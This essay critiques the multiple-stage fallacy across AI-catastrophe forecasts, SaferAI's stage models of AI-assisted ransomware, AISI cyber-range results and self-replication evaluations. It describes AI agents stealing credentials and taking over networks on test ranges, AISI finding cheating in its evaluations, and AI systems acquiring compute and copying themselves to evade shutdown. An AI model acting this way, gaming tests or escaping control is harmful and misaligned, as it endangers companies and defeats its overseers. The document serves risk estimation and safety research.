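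An estimate above 27% requires a different view of the first two stages. By Adelstein's account, Yudkowsky and Soares think ordinary training has about a 0% chance of working. Changing that figure alone in his calculation gives 8.6%, and also using the 60% figures for stages 3 and 4 gives 26%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how well training works, which more careful calculation would not settle.

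Harms recommended replacing the five stages with two ways to avoid catastrophe. Humanity might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning shot, or might build it and be fine. Adelstein's numbers translate into a 15% chance of not building it (counting shutdowns after near misses) and a 97% chance of being fine if it is built. The total risk is still 2.6%, but Adelstein would have to defend the 97% directly. Harms thought anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe below 5% if superintelligence is built is overconfident or uninformed.

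### Routes that avoid the five stages

Adelstein's calculation treats humanity as safe from misaligned AI once any one of the five safeguards works. Harms objected that even if the vast majority of superintelligent systems were aligned, a single power-hungry one might be able to hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all life. People might also lose control gradually, as AI outcompeted them, without any system attempting a takeover.

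Such routes could matter a lot, because by Adelstein's numbers alignment works at stage 2 or 3 in 82% of all futures. If one rogue system still caused a catastrophe in 3% of those, that would add 2.5 percentage points and almost double his estimate.

Misuse, in which people deliberately use AI for something terrible, is another route. Adelstein accounted for it by giving about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in ways other than misalignment. If the two figures don't overlap, his total risk from AI is nearly 11%, and three quarters of it lies outside the five stages. Harms considered this relevant because the book's title doesn't specify how everyone dies. But this other risk doesn't show that 2.6% is too low for misalignment, which is all Adelstein meant that figure to cover.

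### Twenty-four requirements for survival

Pessimists about AI also multiply probabilities. Soares's list of conditions for survival took this form, as does Harms's argument that every part of an alignment plan has to hold. A fictional dialogue between Doomimir, a pessimist, and Simplicia, who is more hopeful, applies the criticism of multiple-stage estimates to these arguments.

Doomimir argues that AI systems that behave well while they are weaker than people may stop behaving well once they are stronger. Doomimir expects perhaps two dozen things to change between the two periods. Even if developers foresee three quarters of them, Doomimir says, some of their solutions will fail on the first try, and failure then is fatal. Simplicia asks whether this argument is an example of the multiple-stage fallacy.

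In Simplicia's example, the correct probability of some claim is 90%. A sceptic splits it into 24 smaller claims that must all be true, gives each 95%, treats them as independent and gets 0.95²⁴, or 29%. To reach 90% that way, the sceptic would have to give each claim about 99.6%, which sounds extreme. Simplicia takes this as a clue that the smaller claims are not independent.

The 95% and the 90% can both be correct. Suppose there is a 90% chance that what a system learned in training carries over to new situations, in which case it meets all 24 requirements. Otherwise it has an independent 50% chance of meeting each one. The chance of meeting any particular requirement is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%, and the chance of meeting all 24 is almost exactly 90%.

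Simplicia expects something like this because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that also work on new examples. She compares alignment to image generation. Image generators exist, even though a sceptic could once have listed hands, birds, composition and colour as separate problems and concluded that nobody would solve them all at once. Doomimir calls her question stupid and doesn't answer it.

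A commenter gave the better reply that nobody solved image generation on the first try. Early generators produced bizarre pictures, but these did no particular harm, and developers improved the generators step by step. The comparison supports Simplicia's claim that many problems can have a shared solution, but it gives much less reason to think that developers would find that solution before the first fatal failure.

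Another commenter illustrated the mistake of assuming independence with a jar of jelly beans that are either all red, all green or all blue. Multiplying 1/3 by itself 100 times gives a chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ of drawing 100 blue beans. The right answer is 1/3, because once the first bean is blue, the rest are certain to be blue. Drawing beans does not change the jar, so the draws are linked only by a hidden fact, the jar's colour. An AI system that gained copies of itself at each stage would be more like a jar that gains blue beans each time a blue one is drawn.

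A third commenter joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. On this view, multiplying the probabilities is valid, and the mistakes are treating optional stages as required and failing to imagine a world in which the earlier stages have already happened. Someone else added that reluctance to give high probabilities is enough by itself to make the product for a long list of stages too low.

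Doomimir may also be treating an optional stage as required. One reader suggested that improving safeguards could keep each new generation of AI unable to do fatal harm, even if it was misaligned. The moment when all 24 solutions have to work would then keep being postponed and might never arrive. The same reader thought that controlling superintelligence this way was as doubtful as aligning it, at least without a pause in AI development.

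A run of successes can be a bad sign, depending on what the successes were. The commenter who defended the chain rule imagined a team that notices and fixes three problems in a row. All three fixes worked, but the team prevented none of the problems, so we should be less confident that it will prevent a fourth. We should be more confident in a team that had prevented all three.

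## SaferAI's step-by-step models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Unlike forecasters of AI catastrophe, analysts of cyberattacks can base some of their stage probabilities on past cases, because ransomware gangs attack companies every week. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, to estimate how much more damage attackers would do with help from AI.

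The nine scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals missile designs. In each, the expected annual damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. To estimate the probability of success, SaferAI splits the attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour. Each of the catalogue's 14 tactics is something the attacker aims to achieve, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another.

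One scenario is a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees. A gang of about ten people, with about $1 million, breaks in through a flawed web application, copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. For each tactic, the table gives the authors' most likely value when the gang has no useful AI, and what the authors assume the gang has already gained.

| Tactic | Chance of success | Earlier gain assumed |
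|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and preparing tools | 100% | None |
| Initial access (getting in) | 60% | Scanning has found a vulnerable application |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 50% | None in particular |
| Privilege escalation (getting administrator rights) | 70% | None in particular |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | 85% | Administrator rights |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 65% | Administrator rights |
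| Collection (gathering data) | 90% | Administrator rights |
| Command and control (staying in contact) | 90% | None in particular |
| Exfiltration (sending the data out) | 85% | None in particular |
| Impact (encrypting files) | 80% | Extensive control of the network |
| All of them | 6.4% | |

If ten such gangs each make 200 attempts a year and each success causes about $0.8 million of damage, the total damage is about $102 million a year.

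### Adding AI to the estimates

SaferAI used two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. It asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine human cybersecurity experts answered for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the experts by answering as five invented specialists.

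Each answer came with a range, which SaferAI turned into a probability distribution. SaferAI combined the distributions in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others. In Monte Carlo sampling, a computer draws a random value for every factor, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to get a spread of possible annual damage.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and it generally rose further for AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. In the other two scenarios, the estimate fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the original estimates. In the ransomware scenario, where the authors could compare simulated and human experts, the two groups gave similar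 probabilities. But the human experts expected far larger increases in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large, because they gave higher figures for quantities such as the number of gangs. The authors call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### Conditioning each tactic on the one before

The chain rule conditions each tactic on all the earlier ones, but Murray and colleagues ask experts to condition only on the tactic immediately before. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ stand for success at the first three tactics, and B for the AI system's benchmark score, their calculation is:

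P(attack succeeds) = P(s₁ given B) × P(s₂ given s₁ and B) × P(s₃ given s₂ and B) × …

They justify this by pointing out that every tactic is necessary, so an attack that fails at any of them cannot succeed.

The shortcut is correct if "success at tactic 2" means that the attacker passed tactic 1 and then tactic 2. Success at tactic 2 then implies success at tactic 1, so also conditioning on tactic 1 changes nothing. The fact that every stage is necessary is not enough to justify the shortcut. In the earlier example of ten attackers, six of whom carry tools for exactly two of three stages, every stage is necessary and the shortcut gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, but none of the ten can pass all three. The shortcut also gives 0.1 for the other population with the same pairwise figures, in which two attackers in ten pass all three.

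Experts could easily confuse the two meanings, because the order of the tactics in the calculation may not match their order in the attack. An intruder might get administrator rights on one machine, move to another and have to get them again, so the expert cannot simply picture someone who has finished one tactic and is about to start the next.

The network also treats each tactic as either succeeding or failing, so it doesn't distinguish an intruder with administrator rights on one laptop from one with a password that opens every machine in the company. The total can still be right, because the chain rule only requires the average chance of success among the intruders who reach each stage. But the expert has to work out that average without help, allowing for weaker intruders having dropped out at earlier stages, as in the stolen-credentials example.

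SaferAI tried to do this in the ransomware scenario, as the last column of the table shows, so its 6.4% does not treat the stages as independent. Some of the human experts reasoned the same way. They put the chance of success at the impact stage close to 100% for attackers with very capable AI, because anyone who had completed the earlier tactics would know the layout of the system.

SaferAI was less careful about what earlier successes reveal about the victim. For execution, discovery and lateral movement, it cites the same estimate that about half of companies have software that monitors the whole network for intruders. But intruders who have already run malicious code are more likely to be in a company without that software. Suppose execution succeeds 30% of the time in companies with the software and 70% of the time in the rest. Only 30% of the remaining intruders then face the software.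 Suppose also that discovery succeeds 75% of the time with the software and 95% without it, and lateral movement 50% and 80%. The averages for all companies still match the table, but the total rises from 6.4% to 7.5%.

### Asking experts to suppose an earlier success

SaferAI's summary of the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, gives an example of a question put to experts: how likely would a given attacker be to succeed with a given technique against a given target, using an AI system of a given ability? The question does not mention whether the attacker has already succeeded at an earlier stage.

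An earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025), described a gang that sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware, spreads through the network and steals data or money. The study made each step explicitly conditional on all the earlier ones. Experts estimated only the malware step and were instructed to assume that the phishing had worked.

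The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. They raised this to 30–35% with the AI systems available at the time, and to 40–65% with one that could solve the hardest puzzles in Cybench. Only seven people answered every question, and the authors discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

The pilot does not show whether the instruction changed anyone's answer, because nobody made the estimate without it. The instruction should have made some difference, because several participants asked how well defended the company was, and a company whose staff have just fallen for a phishing email is probably less well defended than average. But people may adjust too little when they only suppose that something has succeeded, as the Princeton students did. In a better test, one group would suppose that the phishing had worked, and another would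 see the records of a real intrusion that had reached the same stage.

### When an attacker repeats a tactic

Murray and colleagues ask for one joint probability for all uses of a tactic, though attackers may use it several times. They point out that this can hide a gain in the attacker's capability. An intruder who has found a way to move from one machine to another may be able to reuse it, so later moves become more likely to succeed.

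Suppose an attack includes three moves. The intruder has a 72% chance of succeeding at the first and, after finding a working method, a 95% chance at each of the other two. The chance of completing all three is 0.72 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 65%, which is the value in the table. An expert who forgot that the intruder could reuse the method would calculate 0.72³, or 37%, which would lower the estimated probability of the whole attack from 6.4% to 3.7%.

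The model can therefore include growth in the attacker's capability, but only if the expert calculates its effect correctly. The 65% does not show whether the expert accounted for this growth, because three moves with a constant 87% chance would give about the same figure. The paper acknowledges that this asks a lot of the experts, who have to imagine how often the attacker will repeat a tactic and how each success affects the next, and then combine all this into one number.

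### What the benchmark score leaves out

SaferAI expects the benchmark score to reflect some of the correlation between tactics. An AI system that is better at exploiting software may also be better at finding a way through a network. If experts raise both probabilities when the score goes up, the model accounts for this shared cause.

But the score measures only the AI system. The gang's skill and the victim's defences also affect several tactics. Gangs in the ransomware scenario vary, and some of the human experts thought AI would help the weaker ones most. The correlation may be smaller than this variation suggests, because ransomware operators reportedly give better-defended targets to more capable gangs.

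The score also stays the same throughout the attack. An intruder who steals an administrator's password halfway through has a much better chance of reaching the next machine, but the score doesn't change because the AI system is the same. Only the experts' conditional probabilities can account for the password's effect.

The sampling method handles one kind of correlation well. Each run takes all its factors from a single expert, so an optimist's numbers are never multiplied by a pessimist's. This avoids the error that came from averaging the numbers of Carlsmith's reviewers before multiplying them.

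### How far the ransomware estimate could move

If getting administrator rights made every later tactic certain to succeed, the probability of the whole attack would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21%, and the annual damage would be $336 million instead of $102 million. Gains from privilege escalation could therefore raise the original estimate by a factor of 3.3 at most, if the first three values are right. The real error is probably much smaller, because the authors had already assumed administrator rights for several of the later tactics. Their uncertainty about the number of gangs, which they put between 1 and 40, is larger than this error.

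Accounting for alerted defenders would lower the estimate. The authors note that an intruder may get in but leave traces that make later tactics harder, and a model that records only success or failure misses this. Suppose half of the intruders who reach the last tactic have set off an alert, and this cuts their chance of encrypting the files from 80% to 40%. The total falls from 6.4% to 4.8%. The authors also left out new defences that companies might adopt in response to AI, because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster.

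These omissions matter more when someone uses the model to choose a defence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists finding an attack's bottleneck steps as one use of SaferAI's approach. The model can show the effect of making lateral movement harder, but it can show the effect of resetting passwords only if an expert re-estimates the later probabilities.

### Success that pays for more attacks

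Attackers can also carry gains from one attack to the next. The ransomware model implies that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms before costs, roughly twice its assumed funds. The gang could spend some of that on better tools or more staff, but the model keeps its skill and its 200 attempts a year constant.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that the number of attacks might rise sharply if they became very profitable, and that companies would improve their defences if they lost too much money. The commenter thought it would be better to ask experts directly for the total annual damage, so that they could take such effects into account.

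SaferAI agreed that its models assume the factors are independent, and that being static is probably their biggest drawback. But its experts had found narrow questions easier to answer. If asked for the total damage, they might each imagine a different scenario, and nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the facts or had understood the question differently. The commenter replied that agreement on narrow questions could hide a disagreement about how to combine the answers. SaferAI hopes to ask both kinds of question and use the answers about total damage to check the detailed models.

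One gang's attack can also make another gang more capable. One of the nine scenarios concerns criminals who steal passwords and sell them. Most of the damage happens after the sale, when a buyer uses the passwords in a new attack. Murray and colleagues estimated that damage only roughly, and suggested linking this model to the ransomware one. The probability of initial access in the ransomware model would then have to reflect the passwords the gang had bought.

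### Why SaferAI kept the models simple

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues noted that assuming independence causes problems when people combine the probabilities of separate claims in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

SaferAI considered building an attack tree for a typical company network, but networks differ too much for one tree to represent them all, and there is little data on any particular design. A detailed tree would also need more estimates than experts could realistically provide. With so many dependencies and so little data, SaferAI was concerned that the model would overfit, matching a few known cases closely but working badly on others.

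SaferAI's companion review, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), lists copulas as a tool, but SaferAI decided against using them here because experts would have had to estimate the strength of each dependence. SaferAI was unsure whether bad estimates would be better than none.

In the ransomware scenario, each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and a written reason for each of the 50 estimates. The process took weeks or months. SaferAI saved time by not asking about any factor that was already at 85% or more without AI.

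Recording one important gain by the attacker would not add many estimates. Suppose the model tracked whether the intruder had a network-wide password, and that this affected only two of the factors experts estimate, lateral movement and impact. At each of the five levels of AI ability, each expert would give the chance of finding such a password and a second probability for each of the two tactics. That would add 15 estimates to the original 50.

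## A step-by-step product compared with whole attacks on a cyber range

SaferAI had no record of complete attacks to check its 6.4% against. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a check in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They wanted AI companies to adopt common minimum thresholds for dangerous capabilities. To estimate the harm from cyberattacks, they needed the probability that an attempt to take over a company's network succeeds. One of their two estimates is the product of eight stage probabilities.

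| Stage | Chance of success | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | 1.00 |
| Initial access | 60% | 0.60 |
| Execution | 50% | 0.30 |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 0.21 |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 0.137 |
| Collection | 90% | 0.123 |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 0.104 |
| Impact | 80% | 0.084 |

The values come from SaferAI's ransomware scenario. Anterola and colleagues left out the discovery and command-and-control stages, so their product is 0.084 rather than SaferAI's 0.064.

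The paper's other figure comes from a cyber range, a simulated network on which researchers can run attacks safely. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 runs, or 0.60. The paper treats this figure and the step-by-step product of 0.084 as estimates of the same quantity, and leaves the sevenfold difference as an open question. Its harm totals use 0.60, which gives $18 billion a year of AI-enabled damage from the two kinds of attack the figure applies to, if anyone could use the model. Using 0.084 would give $2.5 billion.

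### Conditional factors and neglected correlation

Anterola and colleagues define their factors as conditional probabilities but also say that the model neglects correlation between stages. These statements conflict, because correct conditional probabilities already include the correlation. In their section on biological weapons, they say that the conditional probabilities should account for a team's general competence, but they did not adjust the borrowed cyber values to do so.

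The paper also assumes a success rate without AI for each kind of attack, so we can set the products beside those rates.

| Kind of attack | Stages below 100% | Product | Assumed success rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 2 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| Business email fraud | 3 | 0.168 | 0.17 |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 6 | 0.037 | 0.20 |
| Takeover of a company network | 7 | 0.084 | 0.50 |
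| Unknown flaws used against hardened targets | 7 | 0.014 | 0.20 |
| Strategic attack on a whole country | 7 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

For short chains, the product almost exactly matches the assumed success rate, while for long chains it is too low by factors of 5 to 24. This looks like the problem Soares complained about, in which the total depends on the number of stages. But the assumed rates are weak evidence because, unlike the range results, they were not measured. The paper sets them, along with the number of attempts and the damage per success, so that all the attacks add up to $500 billion a year. For network takeovers it assumes 50,000 attempts with a 0.50 chance each, but about 300,000 attempts at 0.084 would cause the same total damage with the same damage per success.

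### The Last Ones

The range is "The Last Ones", built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The range simulates a corporate network with four subnets and about 20 machines. According to The Decoder, the AI agent starts without credentials and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move through the network and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

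AISI divides the attack into 32 steps. Each step is a checkpoint on the way to the goal, not a single command, and the agent can try many things before it reaches the next one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* confirms that the steps form sequential chains, starting when the attacker first has access to the network.

Each run in the main results has a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the agent learns whether it has completed the whole task but gets no signal about partial progress. The network has no active defenders or defensive software, and actions that would set off an alert carry no penalty.

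| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had only 10 million tokens per run, and only five of the Opus 4.5 runs had the full 100 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 3 completions out of 10 for GPT-5.5 instead of 2.

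Anterola and colleagues list Mythos Preview with an average of 22 steps and 6 completions, but these figures come from different runs. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the average of 22 for ten runs that produced 3 completions. The 6 completions came a month later, from a newer version of the model.

A 2026 paper by Folkerts and colleagues is the primary account of the range. According to Anterola and colleagues, it found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The 0.60 is therefore the success rate at one budget and would probably rise with a larger one, while the product of stage probabilities does not specify a budget.

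### What an average of 22 steps implies

Suppose every step has the same chance p of success, and a run ends at the first step the agent cannot get past. The average number of steps completed is then p + p² + … + p³². The average is 22 when p is about 0.976, and the chance of completing all 32 steps is then 0.976³², or 46%.

Ten runs from such a model would produce 2 or fewer completions 9% of the time and 6 or more 28% of the time. Both results in Anterola and colleagues' table are therefore compatible with a constant chance of success at every step and no growth in the attacker's capability.

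An expert who gave no step more than a 95% chance would have given the whole attack no more than 19%. If we group the 32 steps into seven equal stages, 46% for the whole attack corresponds to about 90% per stage, while the seven uncertain stages in the product average 70%.

The average alone is weak evidence of how many runs finished. An average of 22 steps could mean that 69% of runs finished and the rest stopped before completing step 1, or that every run stalled at step 22 and none finished. Growth in capability during an attack would push the results towards the first pattern, because an agent that got through the early steps would rarely fail later.

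The published results lean slightly the other way. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 220 steps over its ten runs, 96 of them in the three complete attacks. The seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, whereas the constant-chance model predicts about 13. The Opus 4.6 results lean the same way. Its average of 16 steps implies a 95.3% chance of success at each step and about two complete attacks in ten runs, but it completed none.

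With so few runs, this could be luck, or some of the later steps could be especially hard. The second explanation fits Folkerts and colleagues' finding that lateral movement and exfiltration were the bottlenecks. Another model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If the later steps get harder faster than an agent gets stronger, they could hide its growth. AISI warns that these records don't show whether a run stalled because the agent lacked the skill for a particular step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

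If the later version had averaged 22 steps across its ten runs, six of which were completions, its four failed runs would have averaged only 7 steps. That would have looked like strong evidence of growth, but it would have come from combining results from two versions of the model.

### Two different attacks

The stage values describe a gang of about ten people with no useful AI, because Anterola and colleagues used SaferAI's starting values, before any adjustment for AI. The range result of 0.60 describes the later version of Mythos Preview, one of the most capable AI models of April 2026. In February, the result for Opus 4.6 was zero. The product of the stage values is 0.084 whichever model we compare it with, so someone making the comparison in February could have concluded that it was too high.

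Anterola and colleagues emphasise a different mismatch. SaferAI's values are for ransomware, while The Last Ones is about taking over a network. SaferAI's experts expected AI to help most with initial access and execution, but the bottlenecks on the range are lateral movement and exfiltration. Anterola and colleagues therefore tried other values for those two stages, from 50% to 80% for lateral movement and from 70% to 95% for exfiltration. The product stayed between about 0.05 and 0.12, so those two stages cannot account for the gap.

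The two attacks also begin and end at different stages. The range gives the agent access to the network, so the 60% for initial access does not belong in the comparison. The range also seems to have no counterpart to encrypting a company's files, the last stage of SaferAI's scenario. SaferAI assumed that about half of companies have software that monitors the whole network for intruders, whereas The Last Ones has none. The last row of the table uses the invented figures from the previous section for companies without that software, 70% for execution and 80% for lateral movement.

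| Change, added to those above it | Product | 0.60 divided by the product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 7.2 |
| The attacker already has access | 0.139 | 4.3 |
| The attacker doesn't encrypt anything | 0.174 | 3.4 |
| No company has monitoring software | 0.300 | 2.0 |

These changes remove most of the gap before we account for the AI model's ability. The remaining factor of two is within sampling uncertainty, since the usual 95% interval for 6 completions in 10 runs is 0.26 to 0.88.

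A difference between the targets probably matters too. SaferAI's percentages average over many companies, some of which have no flaw that the gang could use. AISI's experts built The Last Ones with vulnerabilities that lead from one step to the next, so a route to the end always exists, though an attacker may fail to find it.

Hidden skill affects the comparison in a similar way, because SaferAI's values average over strong and weak gangs, while all ten runs on the range used the same model. Skill therefore varies much less between the runs than between gangs, though an early choice of approach could still help or hurt an agent for the rest of a run.

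Measuring stages separately can also make their product too high. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the AI security company Irregular, grew out of the observation that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Multiplying success rates from single tasks would leave out those failures.

### How much could growth explain?

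An agent on The Last Ones starts with no credentials, steals some, and uses them to reach machines it could not reach before. But SaferAI already assumed that the gang had gained administrator rights by the later stages, so the 0.084 includes some of this growth in access.

If the attacker had to pass every stage in the table, growth in capability could not plausibly close the gap, because the total cannot exceed the 60% chance of initial access. Even if each success from initial access onwards doubled the odds of the next, as in the worked model, the total would be 0.33.

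Growth can make a larger difference when the attacker starts with access. The probabilities of the remaining stages multiply to 0.139 without further growth. If the attacker's odds double after each success, counting the initial access as the first, the product rises to 0.56, close to the observed 0.60. Doubling is a generous assumption, because the stage values already include some growth.

Retrying gives the same result even if the attacker's capability doesn't grow. Suppose the attacker can make a second, independent attempt at any stage it fails, and keeps everything gained so far. The chance of success rises from 50% to 75% for execution, from 70% to 91% for privilege escalation, and so on. The product for the remaining stages is again 0.56.

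The range makes this kind of persistence easy, because failed attempts don't alert anyone and 100 million tokens allow many of them. Second attempts are not fully independent, since an agent may fail twice for the same reason, and SaferAI's experts may already have allowed for some retries. In a defended company, each failure would also give the defenders another chance to notice. But we can't tell from ten completed or failed runs whether an attacker gets stronger or simply keeps trying.

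McFadyen and colleagues found some evidence that keeping progress matters in other fields. They compared spending a fixed token budget on one long run with splitting it among several shorter ones. Splitting helped least on tasks, such as software engineering, in which the agent's earlier actions changed a persistent environment. The comparison did not include The Last Ones, and it does not separate the effect of keeping earlier work from the effect of getting better at the next part.

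### Newer models and a harder range

The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones by July 2026. In December AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the main difference is that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and nobody deliberately planted a route through it.

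Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short by a technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Comparing 12 out of 12 with the old product of 0.084 would widen the gap from sevenfold to twelvefold, but the change would come entirely from better AI and a different test.

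The models were much closer on shorter tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra on individual network-attack tasks. A small difference like this can become large over a long chain. In an attack of 32 independent tasks, a 94% chance of success at each would give a 14% chance overall, while a 99.5% chance at each would give 85%. Zero Energy is not a chain of Irregular's tasks, so this calculation doesn't explain the result by itself, but it shows that two models can differ greatly on whole attacks even if neither becomes more capable during the attack.

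The new range also partly answers the objection about weak defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection, which looks for malicious activity on each machine. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought the network might be more secure than many real company networks.

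The range still had no security team and no automated response to an intrusion. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials from theft, because it did not work well with how the simulation ran. This matters especially for growth in the attacker's capability, because Credential Guard is meant to stop an intruder from using control of one machine to get into others.

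*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that realistic tests now probably need active defenders, human or otherwise, who can detect and counter an attack. It adds that such tests cost more and that their results depend on how good the defenders are. If nobody responds to the attack, a range can measure what an attacker gains by succeeding but not what the attacker loses by being noticed.

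AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Some runs may therefore have finished through a shortcut that the test's designers did not intend, so anyone using completion counts to estimate growth would need to check how each run reached the end.

### Starting runs halfway

In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models imitate connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, as an attacker normally would have to. But AISI had no matching runs without this advantage, and the two Astra models succeeded every time, so the results don't show whether it helped. AISI plans to fix the error and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

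Comparing those positions will show how much the early part of the attack lowers the overall success rate. To isolate the effect of capability growth, researchers would also need the late-start experiment from the worked model. On The Last Ones, for example, they could save the network at step 16 of a successful run, start fresh agents there, and randomly give some of them the extra credentials, tools and notes the earlier agent collected.

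Researchers would learn more by withholding things that help but are not essential, such as a second administrator account or a map of the network, than by withholding something a step requires. If step 17 requires a particular password, agents without it will fail because of the way AISI built the chain. Their failure would not show how much stronger attackers become in networks with several possible routes.

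Evaluators could separate the effect of the agent's memory from that of the stolen credentials by giving a fresh agent only the credentials or only the earlier agent's notes.

A fair test of multiplying stage probabilities would use one model and one range. Researchers would measure the success rate at each stage from a standard starting state, multiply the rates, and compare the product with the success rate of complete runs at the same total budget. They would also have to record how many agents reached and passed each step, because averages and completion counts don't show where the failures occur.

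The cost is modest if the range is neither too easy nor too hard for the model. In the worked model, detecting a difference as large as the one between 50% and 80% took about 40 attackers in each group. AISI put the price of a full 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, so 80 such runs would cost about $6,800. Runs that began at step 16 would probably need fewer tokens.

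## AI systems that acquire money, computing power and copies of themselves

When a run on a cyber range ends, everything the AI agent has stolen disappears. An AI system operating outside human control could keep its gains and build on them. It could spend money on computing power and use that to run more copies of itself, which could earn more money and make more attempts at whatever the system was trying to do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) says that METR introduced this threat model in 2024 under the name "rogue replication", which covers agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

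The attacker state for such a system has to record its money, its computing power and the number of copies running. It also needs a separate entry for skill, because a system can gain all three without becoming more skilled.

### Tests of the separate steps

AISI's benchmark RepliBench (2025) splits self-replication into four groups of tasks: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), setting the model up on new computers, and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. But as Air and colleagues point out, RepliBench scores the tasks separately and never runs them as one chain.

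If attempts are independent, an agent needs only a 6.7% chance on each one to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If a chain needs one task of this difficulty from each of the four groups, an agent that gets a single attempt at each would complete the chain about once in 50,000 tries, while an agent that gets ten attempts at each, and keeps its progress, would complete it 6% of the time. Both situations occur in practice. An agent can rerun a failed command as often as it likes, but a cloud company that spots one false identity may look harder at the next.

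The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the models of 2025 did well on RepliBench's tasks for obtaining computing power but could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use to verify their customers. An agent that breaks into someone else's computer avoids these checks because it needs no account.

AI models' success rates on self-replication tasks in AISI's tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the improvement came only in controlled, simplified environments.

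Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because their two studies of it conflicted. They judged replication, deception and six other properties separately, and did not model how they might combine.

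### A score that averages, then multiplies

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does combine them. It scores 13 language models on three factors: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. One of its 29 tasks is self-replication, which has 35 items covering finding and copying a model's files, setting the model up on another machine and running commands.

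Huang and colleagues write that aggregating the success rates of these sub-tasks gives an estimate of a model's ability to replicate itself. They give no formula for that step and no separate result for self-replication. The rest of their rule is explicit. They average the tasks within each aspect of a factor, so a model's autonomy score is the average of its self-replication score and its score on a software engineering benchmark. They then average the aspects within each factor, and multiply the three factors:

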